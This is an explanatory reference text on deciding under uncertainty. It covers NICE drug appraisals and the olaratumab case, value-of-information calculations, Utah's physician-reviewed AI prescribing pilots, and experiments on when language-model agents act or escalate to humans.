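A bank gets a new result every trading day, but doctors may need years of follow-up to learn whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to pay for, often judges a drug soon after regulators license it, when the evidence is still limited. Its committees can accept the drug, refuse it, restrict it to some patients, or let the NHS use it for a few years while researchers collect data.

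NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. If a drug costs £12,000 more than existing care and gives the average patient an extra 0.4 QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY gained.

NICE (2022) sets out its cost limits in a manual last updated in March 2026. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost estimate, and must explain its doubts if it refuses a treatment. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must also consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits the estimate leaves out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs a stronger case for the treatment as the cost rises. The old range was £20,000 to £30,000, and the increase was the first in 20 years, according to *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the research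 organisation OHE. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year, and expects the new limits to add three to five.

The committee applies these limits to its most plausible estimate, whereas the refund shop applies its threshold to a lower bound. Uncertainty therefore matters less when a drug's estimated cost is well below the limit than when it is close to the limit, where a small error could reverse the decision.

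### Six possible answers

NICE changed the wording of its recommendations in 2025.

| NICE's wording | When a committee uses it | What it means for the NHS |
|---|---|---|
| "can be used" | The evidence supports the treatment | It must pay, normally within three months |
| "can be used as an option" | The evidence supports it only for some patients or settings | It must pay in those cases |
| can be used "during the managed access period" | A medicine may be worth its price, but the evidence is too uncertain | It pays from a special fund for a limited time |
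| can be used "during the evidence generation period" | A device or digital tool is promising but lacks evidence | It may use the product but has no duty to pay |
| "More research is needed" | The evidence is missing or weak, and a study is appropriate | It has no duty to pay, and use belongs in research |
| "should not be used" | The evidence is poor, and more of it would probably not help | It does not pay |

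Restricting a treatment is a form of narrowing. A committee might limit a drug to patients who meet certain clinical criteria, or to hospitals whose staff have special training.

Managed access is an experiment for medicines that a committee would otherwise refuse. To qualify, a medicine must have a plausible chance of being worth its current price, and trials or patient records must be likely to supply the missing evidence within five years. NICE can't grant a second period of managed access. If the company submits no evidence, NICE withdraws the recommendation. If the new evidence is bad, new patients can no longer get the medicine.

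The rules for devices and digital tools are similar but do not guarantee funding. NICE allows a product only one evidence generation period for each use. In a consultation document on these products, NICE added that the NHS must be able to manage any clinical or financial risk during that period.

A research-only recommendation keeps a treatment out of ordinary care until somebody has studied it. Before making one, a committee considers how long the research would take, whether anyone is likely to fund it, and whether recommending the treatment more widely would make the research harder.

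### A cancer drug that failed its second trial

Olaratumab is an antibody that the drug company Eli Lilly sold for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. In a trial of 133 patients, median survival was 26.5 months for those who took it with doxorubicin, the standard chemotherapy drug, and 14.7 months for those who took doxorubicin alone. If olaratumab had no effect, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0003). European regulators licensed the drug in November 2016 on condition that Lilly supply results from a larger trial, ANNOUNCE.

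Tikhonova, Jones-Hughes and colleagues reviewed Lilly's evidence for NICE in *Olaratumab in Combination with Doxorubicin for Treatment of Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma*. Doctors and patients in the trial knew who was taking olaratumab, and 30 of the 67 patients in the comparison group took it later. Lilly had also extrapolated about four years of survival data to 25 years. The company estimated the cost at £46,076 per QALY, just under the £50,000 that NICE then usually allowed for end-of-life treatments. The reviewers assumed a less optimistic survival forecast, longer infusion times and heavier patients, and got about £60,000. They put the chance that the drug was worth its price at 21%, compared with 54% in Lilly's model.

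NICE refused routine funding for olaratumab in August 2017 but let patients have it through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for managed access to cancer medicines, until the results of ANNOUNCE were available. It also limited the drug to adults who had not yet had chemotherapy for advanced disease, according to *NICE issues technology appraisal guidance on olaratumab in combination with doxorubicin*, by the cancer doctors' society ESMO.

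ANNOUNCE enrolled 509 patients and found no benefit. Median survival was 20.4 months with olaratumab and 19.8 without it, and the disease got worse sooner in patients who took the drug, after 5.4 months instead of 6.8. In *Lartruvo (olaratumab)* (2019), the British medicines regulator MHRA told doctors not to start new patients on olaratumab. Derbyshire Medicines Management's *Olaratumab (Lartruvo)* records that NICE withdrew its guidance because the drug had lost its licence.

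The first trial's 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death ran from 29% to 70%. ANNOUNCE's interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 30% increase, so the two don't overlap. Using the lower bound protects against chance error in a small sample, but not against flaws in a trial or differences between its patients and later ones. Companies also tend to keep developing drugs with unusually good early results, some of which are due to luck.

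Watching patients in ordinary care wouldn't have exposed the problem, because without a comparison group the ineffective drug looked as good as it had in the trial that got it licensed. *Real-world experience with doxorubicin and olaratumab in soft tissue sarcomas* followed 172 patients at eight British cancer units, and their disease got worse after a median of 6.8 months. That was similar to the 6.6 months for patients new to treatment who took olaratumab in the first trial, but patients in ANNOUNCE who never took the drug also went 6.8 months. The British figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted only patients who had completed at least two rounds of treatment.

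NICE's decision still looks reasonable given what it knew in 2017. Refusing the drug until the trial ended might have deprived patients of up to a year of life each, if the first result had been right. Routine funding would have committed the NHS to paying for a drug that was probably too expensive even if that result was right.

### When approval stops the research

ANNOUNCE was already running when NICE made its decision, so letting patients have olaratumab did not prevent the trial. Approval often does prevent further trials, which means it helps current patients but can deprive later ones of better evidence. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies...*, point out that a company has little reason to pay for more trials once NICE has approved its drug. Doctors are also unlikely to think it ethical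 to give some patients the older treatment.

They suggest that a committee work through seven questions:

1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that the NHS couldn't recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could the research go ahead after approval?
5. Will time settle other doubts, such as the future price?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
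7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs?

A treatment can pass the cost-effectiveness test and still not be worth approving yet. Suppose that approving a drug now would gain patients 100 QALYs a year, after allowing for what the money could have done elsewhere. A trial would take three years and couldn't happen after approval, so waiting for it would lose patients 300 QALYs. If better treatment decisions based on the result would then gain them 40 QALYs a year for ten years, the total gain is 400 and the NHS should wait. If a better drug is likely to come along five years after the trial, the gain is only 200, and the NHS should approve the first drug at once.

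Unrecoverable costs are another reason to wait. Suppose a hospital can buy a scanner for £1 million and will need it for ten years. The scanner is equally likely to produce £300,000 of benefit a year or nothing, and a trial elsewhere will show which in three years. Buying now gives an average gain of £500,000. Waiting gives £550,000, because the hospital loses three years of use but never buys a useless scanner. If the hospital could instead rent the scanner for £100,000 a year, the same evidence would justify starting now and stopping if the trial fails, for an average gain of £850,000.

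Price also affects the choice. Claxton and colleagues show that a drug may need to be cheaper than its break-even price before approval is better than a research-only recommendation, because approval can also prevent the NHS from getting the research. If there is enough doubt about whether a drug works or does harm, a research-only recommendation may be right even if the drug is free.

### Whether the promised studies arrive

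Claxton and colleagues also noted in 2012 that NICE had no credible way to enforce a promise to do research. Taking a drug away from patients because its maker hadn't done a study seemed unethical, and companies knew this. NICE's present rules are stricter on paper, since it can withdraw its recommendation when a company fails to collect the agreed data. But NICE doesn't commission research itself, and it has limited influence on the bodies that do, according to *Value of Information Analysis*, a set of slides from the American research funder PCORI.

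In the United States, such promised studies often run late. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on early signs of benefit and require a trial to confirm them. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* found that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* counted 52 requirements to study whether a drug worked. By January 2024 companies had fulfilled 26 and had not started on seven, although the drugs in those seven had been on the market for a median of only 13 months.

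Studies in children missed their deadlines more often. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that companies completed 55% of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, but only 24% by the original date. Half of the 222 had received at least one extension.

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials of cancer drugs finished sooner if they had begun before the FDA approved the drug. Starting early seems to help, though companies that do so may differ in other ways. A regulator can easily act on the finding by refusing to approve a drug until its confirmatory trial is under way.

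A finished study can also fail to answer the question. *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements* (Trigg, Barnish and colleagues, 2023) examined 39 agreements under the Cancer Drugs Fund. Only 17 planned to collect data on every important doubt NICE's committees had raised. The most common doubt was about long-term survival, which an agreement lasting a few years can do little to settle. *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty* (Okediji, Austin and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary analysis by NICE staff, looked at 30 doubts about 12 treatments. The new evidence settled 37% of them, partly settled 17% and left 47% open.

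Unresolved doubts rarely stop NICE from recommending a drug for routine funding. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa (2025), in *Bridging the Uncertainty*, found that NICE recommended 23 of the 24 drugs it reassessed between February 2022 and March 2025, five of them for a narrower group of patients. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months. Companies' estimates of benefit hardly changed in that time, so most of the drugs may have been as good as they first appeared. But the companies supplied both the early and the later estimates, and Trigg and colleagues note that a company can also offer a bigger discount to make up for remaining doubts.

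A discount can sensibly replace a study, because a cheap enough drug is worth buying even if it works less well than its maker hopes. In *OP62 Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*, Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025) link the recent fall in the number of drugs entering the fund to more flexible pricing deals. A discount lets the NHS decide sooner, but without a study nobody learns how well the drug works.

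### What a test is worth to the refund shop

Anyone who can list the possibilities and put odds on them can calculate exactly whether a study is worth its cost. Suppose the refund shop, where an error costs $40 and a perfect review costs $4, has started selling electronics and expects 1,000 refund requests. It believes the software will be right on either 98% or 80% of them, and that the two are equally likely.

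| Who decides the 1,000 requests | Cost if accuracy is 98% | Cost if accuracy is 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $800 | $8,000 | $4,400 |
| Employees | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Whichever is cheaper | $800 | $4,000 | $2,400 |

If the shop has to choose now, it should ask employees every time and pay $4,000. If it could find out the software's accuracy first, it would use the software when accuracy was 98% and employees when it was 80%, at an average cost of $2,400. The difference is the value of perfect information:

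min(4,400, 4,000) − (800 + 4,000)/2 = $1,600.

The expected value of perfect information is the average cost of the best choice made without knowing the truth, minus the average cost of choosing after learning it. No test of the software's accuracy can be worth more than that to the shop.

A real test leaves some doubt. Suppose the shop runs the software in shadow mode on the first 20 requests, then lets it decide the other 980 if it got at most one wrong. The chance that it passes is

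- 0.98²⁰ + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 0.940 if its accuracy is 98%;
- 0.80²⁰ + 20 × 0.20 × 0.80¹⁹ = 0.069 if its accuracy is 80%.

Employees would charge $3,920 in working time for the remaining 980 requests. Errors would cost $784 if the software decided them with 98% accuracy, and $7,840 with 80% accuracy. The expected cost of those requests is therefore

- 0.940 × 784 + 0.060 × 3,920 ≈ $972 if accuracy is 98%;
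- 0.069 × 7,840 + 0.931 × 3,920 ≈ $4,190 if accuracy is 80%.

The average is about $2,580, or about $2,660 with the $80 for the 20 reviews. This small test therefore saves $1,340 of the $1,600 that perfect knowledge would save.

Allowing one error is the right rule for 20 requests. After one error, there is an 83% chance that the software is the 98%-accurate version, and its expected accuracy is 94.9%, above the 90% threshold for acting without review. After two errors, its expected accuracy is 85.0%, below the threshold.

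A longer test makes fewer mistakes, but it leaves fewer requests to benefit from the result.

| Requests in the test | Errors allowed | Expected cost of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $4,000 |
| 20 | 1 | $2,660 |
| 40 | 3 | $2,530 |
| 60 | 4 | $2,510 |
| 100 | 8 | $2,560 |

The cap from earlier in this reference is stricter, since 19 right out of 20 gives a lower bound of only 0.78. If the shop required 29 correct outcomes in a row and otherwise kept asking employees, its expected cost would be about $3,140. The extra $480 protects the shop if it is wrong about the two possibilities. Software with 85% accuracy, which the shop assumed was impossible, would pass the 20-request test 18% of the time but would get 29 in a row right less than 1% of the time. A shop with good evidence for its odds, perhaps from other product lines, can use the shorter test. If it only guessed the odds, it should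 keep the cap.

### Running the test in shadow mode

The $80 for reviews is hardly an extra cost, because without a test, employees would have decided those 20 requests at the same $4 each. The shop only has to run the software alongside them and compare the answers. This is a good reason to start recording on the first day in a new scope, even before anyone plans to automate.

The arrangement depends on people already doing the work. If the shop had good reason to let the software decide from the start, each review in the test would be an added expense.

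Employees should decide before they see the recommendation, or the test will measure how readily they agree with the software. Their own mistakes can also make accurate software fail. If they get 5% of requests wrong, independently of the software, they will disagree with 98%-accurate software on 6.8% of requests, and it would pass the test only 60% of the time instead of 94%. A second employee can review the disagreements, which would be one or two in 20 requests, but this would still miss any request that both the software and the first employee got wrong.

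Shadow mode also can't show how people will behave once the software makes the decisions. Customers who want to cheat may learn which stories it accepts, and a test where employees make every decision won't reveal that.

An employee can work out whether a refund was due without paying it. NICE can't check medicines this way, because nobody can tell whether a drug would have helped a patient who never took it. Researchers had to give people olaratumab to find out that it didn't work.

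### When to do without an experiment

A test is worthless if no result could change the decision. If the software is either 98% or 92% accurate, the shop should automate in both cases, because even at 92% the errors cost $3.20 a request, less than the $4 cost of a review. Finding out which figure is right would therefore save no money.

A test can also be too short to affect the decision. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that the accuracy is 98% and a 90% chance that it is 80%. Even if ten out of ten recommendations were correct, the expected accuracy would stay below 90%, so the shop would keep asking employees whatever the test showed. It would need at least 12 correct recommendations, with no errors, to stop asking.

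When cases are rare, a test may save too little to cover its cost. With the original odds, the 20-request test saves about $1.37 on each later request. If only 50 requests are coming, it saves $41 on the 30 that follow the test. If setting up the software and the comparison costs $200, the shop would need at least 167 requests to make the test worthwhile. With fewer, employees can decide them all.

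Slow outcomes have a similar effect. If it takes two years to learn whether a decision was right and the shop will sell the product for three, the result can help only with requests in the final year. The software may also have changed by then. Cancer drugs often sell for long enough to justify a wait of several years, but a new treatment or a price cut can make the trial out of date before it ends.

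Irreversible harm calls for more caution, because a live test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it later, but a patient can't get back months spent on an ineffective treatment. A shadow test or simulation avoids this harm when it can supply the evidence, as it did for much of the work at Sizewell B. If only live use can supply it, the people running the trial need to limit how many people are exposed and agree beforehand on the result that would stop it. If a single failure would be intolerable, they should leave the decision with a human or not take the action at all.

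## Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to new patients in Utah, a decision that state rules normally leave to licensed clinicians. To limit the risk to patients, the trial lets the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians review its prescriptions, closely at first and then less often.

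Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains the stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

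The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the service in Nolla's proposal. The parties can amend the proposal in writing, so the list of treatments could grow during the trial.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter reviews. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Before the AI can prescribe without prior approval, physicians must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a rule that blocks unsuitable patients. The state wants this record to cover "hundreds of cases", which a first stage of 100 patients could supply only if many of them received several prescriptions. Once the AI prescribes without prior approval, physicians review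 its prescriptions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of them each month.

### What the short list does without a reviewer

The list includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. The AI can't prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer to a physician any patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

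These limits restrict which cases the AI handles and how much harm it can do, even if no physician reviews the prescription. A patient who gets the wrong cream can stop using it, and will usually have only irritated skin or lose a few weeks of treatment. But the list can't prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, every treatment on the list may be wrong, and the patient may wait longer to see a doctor. Some of the exclusions also depend on patients answering truthfully, for example about pregnancy.

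Review before a prescription goes out is escalation, because a physician makes the final decision. Review afterwards can only measure how often the AI was wrong and shorten the time a patient spends on the wrong treatment. A delay of a day or a week in catching an error is usually tolerable for an acne cream but would be much harder to accept for a blood thinner, so the later stages of review are reasonable partly because the list of drugs is so short.

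### The earlier pilot for renewals

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, starting with 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The pilot includes blood thinners, but the AI can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets larger review counts than Nolla's. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

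Across 192 drugs, 250 renewals would average about 1.3 per drug, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence about most of them. The state has since changed this rule. According to the Office's FAQ, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

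The new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes a founder saying that many people come back almost at once for a second or third renewal. If the AI misunderstands a patient's medical history, the mistake may affect all of that patient's renewals, so 250 prescriptions can provide far fewer than 250 independent tests.

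Doctronic's results for its first five months come from a small sample that its own physicians reviewed. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations, or 91%. For the other six or so, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They also thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 cases it passed to a physician.

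A second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, and at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because renewals that the first physician approved got no second review, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. If second physicians would have approved 91% of all the recommendations, as the first physicians did, both would have approved only 85%.

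The choice of figure matters because other Utah pilots have to reach a set level of agreement. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% requirement with 91% and pass it with 97%. Neither figure would meet the requirements for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

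The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, notes that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. That is a fair defence of the 91%, since no system can always agree with physicians who disagree among themselves. But physicians can also make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't show what happened to the patients.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic's analyses rated disagreements between physicians and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. A physician was still authorising every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents reflects the AI and the physicians working together.

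In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which answers the objection only for the first phase.

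### What 100 or 500 clean reviews can show

If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the AI could still be wrong as much as about 3% of the time. If they find none in 500, that figure falls to about 0.6%. It would be 1.2% if they found none in Doctronic's 250, and about 0.24% if they found none in all 1,250.

The 95% requirement allows many more errors than that. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500, it could be as high as about 7%. Some disagreements will be harmless differences of opinion, so the percentage is a poor measure of safety unless someone also rates how serious each one is.

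A sample of 500 patients is also too small to find rare harms. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a dangerous reaction that a careful physician would have foreseen. There is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. The trial would need about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

A trial of any size can miss delayed harms if physicians review the prescriptions too soon. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work. If 500 patients sign up in the first month, physicians could finish reviewing all their prescriptions before anyone knows whose skin improved. An antibiotic such as clindamycin can also make bacteria resistant, which no one can detect from the prescription on the day the AI issues it.

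The count applies only to patients like those in the trial. Suppose the AI makes no mistakes with most patients but is wrong 5% of the time with a group whose skin looks different in photographs. If ten of the first 500 patients belong to this group, there is a 60% chance that all ten get the right prescription. If the group later grew to 30% of patients, the overall error rate would rise to 1.5%, well above the 0.6% maximum that the error-free record seemed to imply, even though the software hadn't changed.

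The software may change too. A founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found it overcautious. Some of the earlier reviews would then apply only to an older version. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce the overcaution. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of a related danger she calls "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

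The weekly sample is supposed to catch such changes, but it can be slow. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and the error rate rises to 2%. Each week's sample has a 33% chance of including an error. On average it would take three weeks to find one, and by then about 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

### What happens when a physician finds an error

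Utah requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI must then stop prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A company that misses a benchmark can't move to the next stage. In the last stage, any reported adverse event or disagreement with a physician triggers an immediate review.

The Office's FAQ doesn't specify how many ordinary errors would send Nolla back to an earlier stage. If physicians found three wrong but harmless prescriptions in a weekly sample of 20, someone would have to decide what to do. The Basel Committee's rules for banks avoid this problem by setting out the consequence of each exception in advance.

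Doctronic's agreement is even less specific. It lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians and how often pharmacists ask for a human review, but it sets no pass marks. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state may ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end it at any time for any reason. These powers are broad enough to stop a dangerous system. But if nobody has defined a disappointing result beforehand, a company and a regulator who both want the pilot to succeed may find it easy to explain one away.

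### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All these calculations assume the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, the true error rate could be twice as high as the clean record suggests.

| Patients reviewed, no errors found | Highest error rate if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch half | If they catch one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
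| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The last column is plausible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

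*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2014) tested how 26 British general practitioners prescribed for 20 invented patients, first alone and then after seeing computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice raised their accuracy from 50% to 58%. It led them to correct a wrong prescription in 13% of cases and to abandon a right one in 5%.

Training in how AI works doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 73% in the group given the mistakes and 85% in the other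 group.

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be for Nolla's patients, if the company is right that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The lower error rate could make real reviewers either better or worse at catching errors. They may have good reason to trust the AI, but a reviewer who has approved 95 prescriptions in a row is probably paying less attention to the next one.

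Reviewers may also lose skill over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found these growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop.

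The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

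The meta-analysis means Utah can't assume that an AI plus a physician is at least as good as either one alone. The state may still have reason to keep the reviews once the AI outperforms physicians, because the meta-analysis measured average performance, and a review can be worth having even if it lowers the average. A physician who spots a skin cancer in the photograph may save a life, which can justify wrongly delaying other patients' acne cream by a few days.

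### When review works

Human review can work well. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and found 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Screening found 81% of cancers with the AI and 74% without it.

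The radiologists in this trial could see the AI's results, so review can be useful without being fully independent. But they were specialists doing their usual work, the AI directed more of their time to the difficult cases, and the researchers waited to find out who had cancer. Utah could copy each of these conditions, though its published rules don't require most of them.

The two physicians who approve Nolla's first prescriptions are supposed to be independent, but both review a prescription the AI has already written. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If the AI's choice misleads both in the same cases, the second physician catches few additional errors. They would be more independent if they looked at the photographs and chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

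Having physicians record their own view before seeing the AI's also has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This could lead physicians to reject good advice when treating patients. It matters less for measuring the AI's error rate, because the state needs to know what physicians would have done without the AI.

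Reviewers also need enough time for each case, and the state's description sets no minimum. Publishing how long each review takes would help, because the record of agreement is worth very little if a physician approves 60 prescriptions in 20 minutes.

The outcomes are harder to see because patients use the cream at home. Nolla's AI already uses facial images, so the company could ask each of the first 500 patients for another photograph after 12 weeks. Patients whose skin got worse might be the least likely to send one, so the company would have to contact those who didn't reply.

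The state could also measure how many errors the reviewers catch. During the first stage, when physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out, it could mix in 20 invented cases with a wrong prescription. If the physicians caught 18, the lower bound on their catch rate would be 72%. A clean record of 500 patients would then rule out only error rates above about 0.8%, instead of the 0.6% that would apply if reviewers caught every error. If they caught only four of the 20, the state would need better reviews before it could learn much from the AI's record.

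## Language-model agents that must act, test or ask

Utah's rules determine which of Nolla's prescriptions a physician sees. Companies that use language models as agents, to run code, search or change records, often let the model decide when to involve a person. An agent that pays a refund without asking anyone has in effect decided that it didn't need to ask. Several experiments from 2026 measure how models choose between acting, gathering more information and handing the decision over.

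### The threshold implied by a model's choices

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the break-even rule, also tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

Most prompts included a hint about how reliable the prediction was likely to be. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose between acting on it and passing the case to a human. The researchers ran 250 cases in each condition and at first specified no costs for mistakes or reviews.

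Every model asked for help less often as the accuracy stated in the hint rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as the model's implied threshold. Suppose a model asks for help in 70% of cases when the hint gives an accuracy of 60%, and in 30% of cases when it gives 90%. The line crosses 50% at an accuracy of 75%, so the model behaves roughly as if that were its threshold.

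The last column of the table shows the shop's expected error cost per refund request at each threshold, at $40 an error.

| Model | Implied threshold | Expected error cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $18.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $17.60 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $7.60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $6.00 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $3.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $3.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | |
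| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask for help more than half the time even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy.

None of these thresholds is wrong, because the models weren't given the costs. But a shop can't predict a model's threshold from its size or developer. If the shop replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else, the threshold could fall from about 0.90, which is what the shop needs, to 0.53. The software would then act on some requests with an expected error cost of $18.80, when a review costs $4.

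The same line also gives a model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers removed the hint, measured how often the model escalated, and used the line to find the accuracy that would produce that rate. If the model in the example escalates 40% of cases without a hint, it behaves as if its accuracy were 82.5%.

By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average implied accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A calibration record that pooled the two kinds of case would hide these errors.

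A model's implied accuracy does little to predict its threshold for acting without help. Mixtral 8x7B tends to ask for help even though it behaves as if it were nearly always right, while GPT-5-mini underestimates its accuracy in most conditions and still tends to act.

These estimates are least reliable for models that hardly respond to the hint. If a model's escalation rate falls only from 60% to 50% as the hinted accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, a three-point change in its escalation rate without a hint would move its implied accuracy by nine points. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point change in 250 cases. If a model distrusts the hint, its estimated threshold will also differ from the one it actually uses.

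### Telling the model what mistakes cost

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking for help, so acting and asking break even at 75% accuracy. They counted a choice as correct if the model asked when the accuracy for that kind of case was below 75%, or acted when it was above. They also varied how much the models could reason before choosing.

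| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

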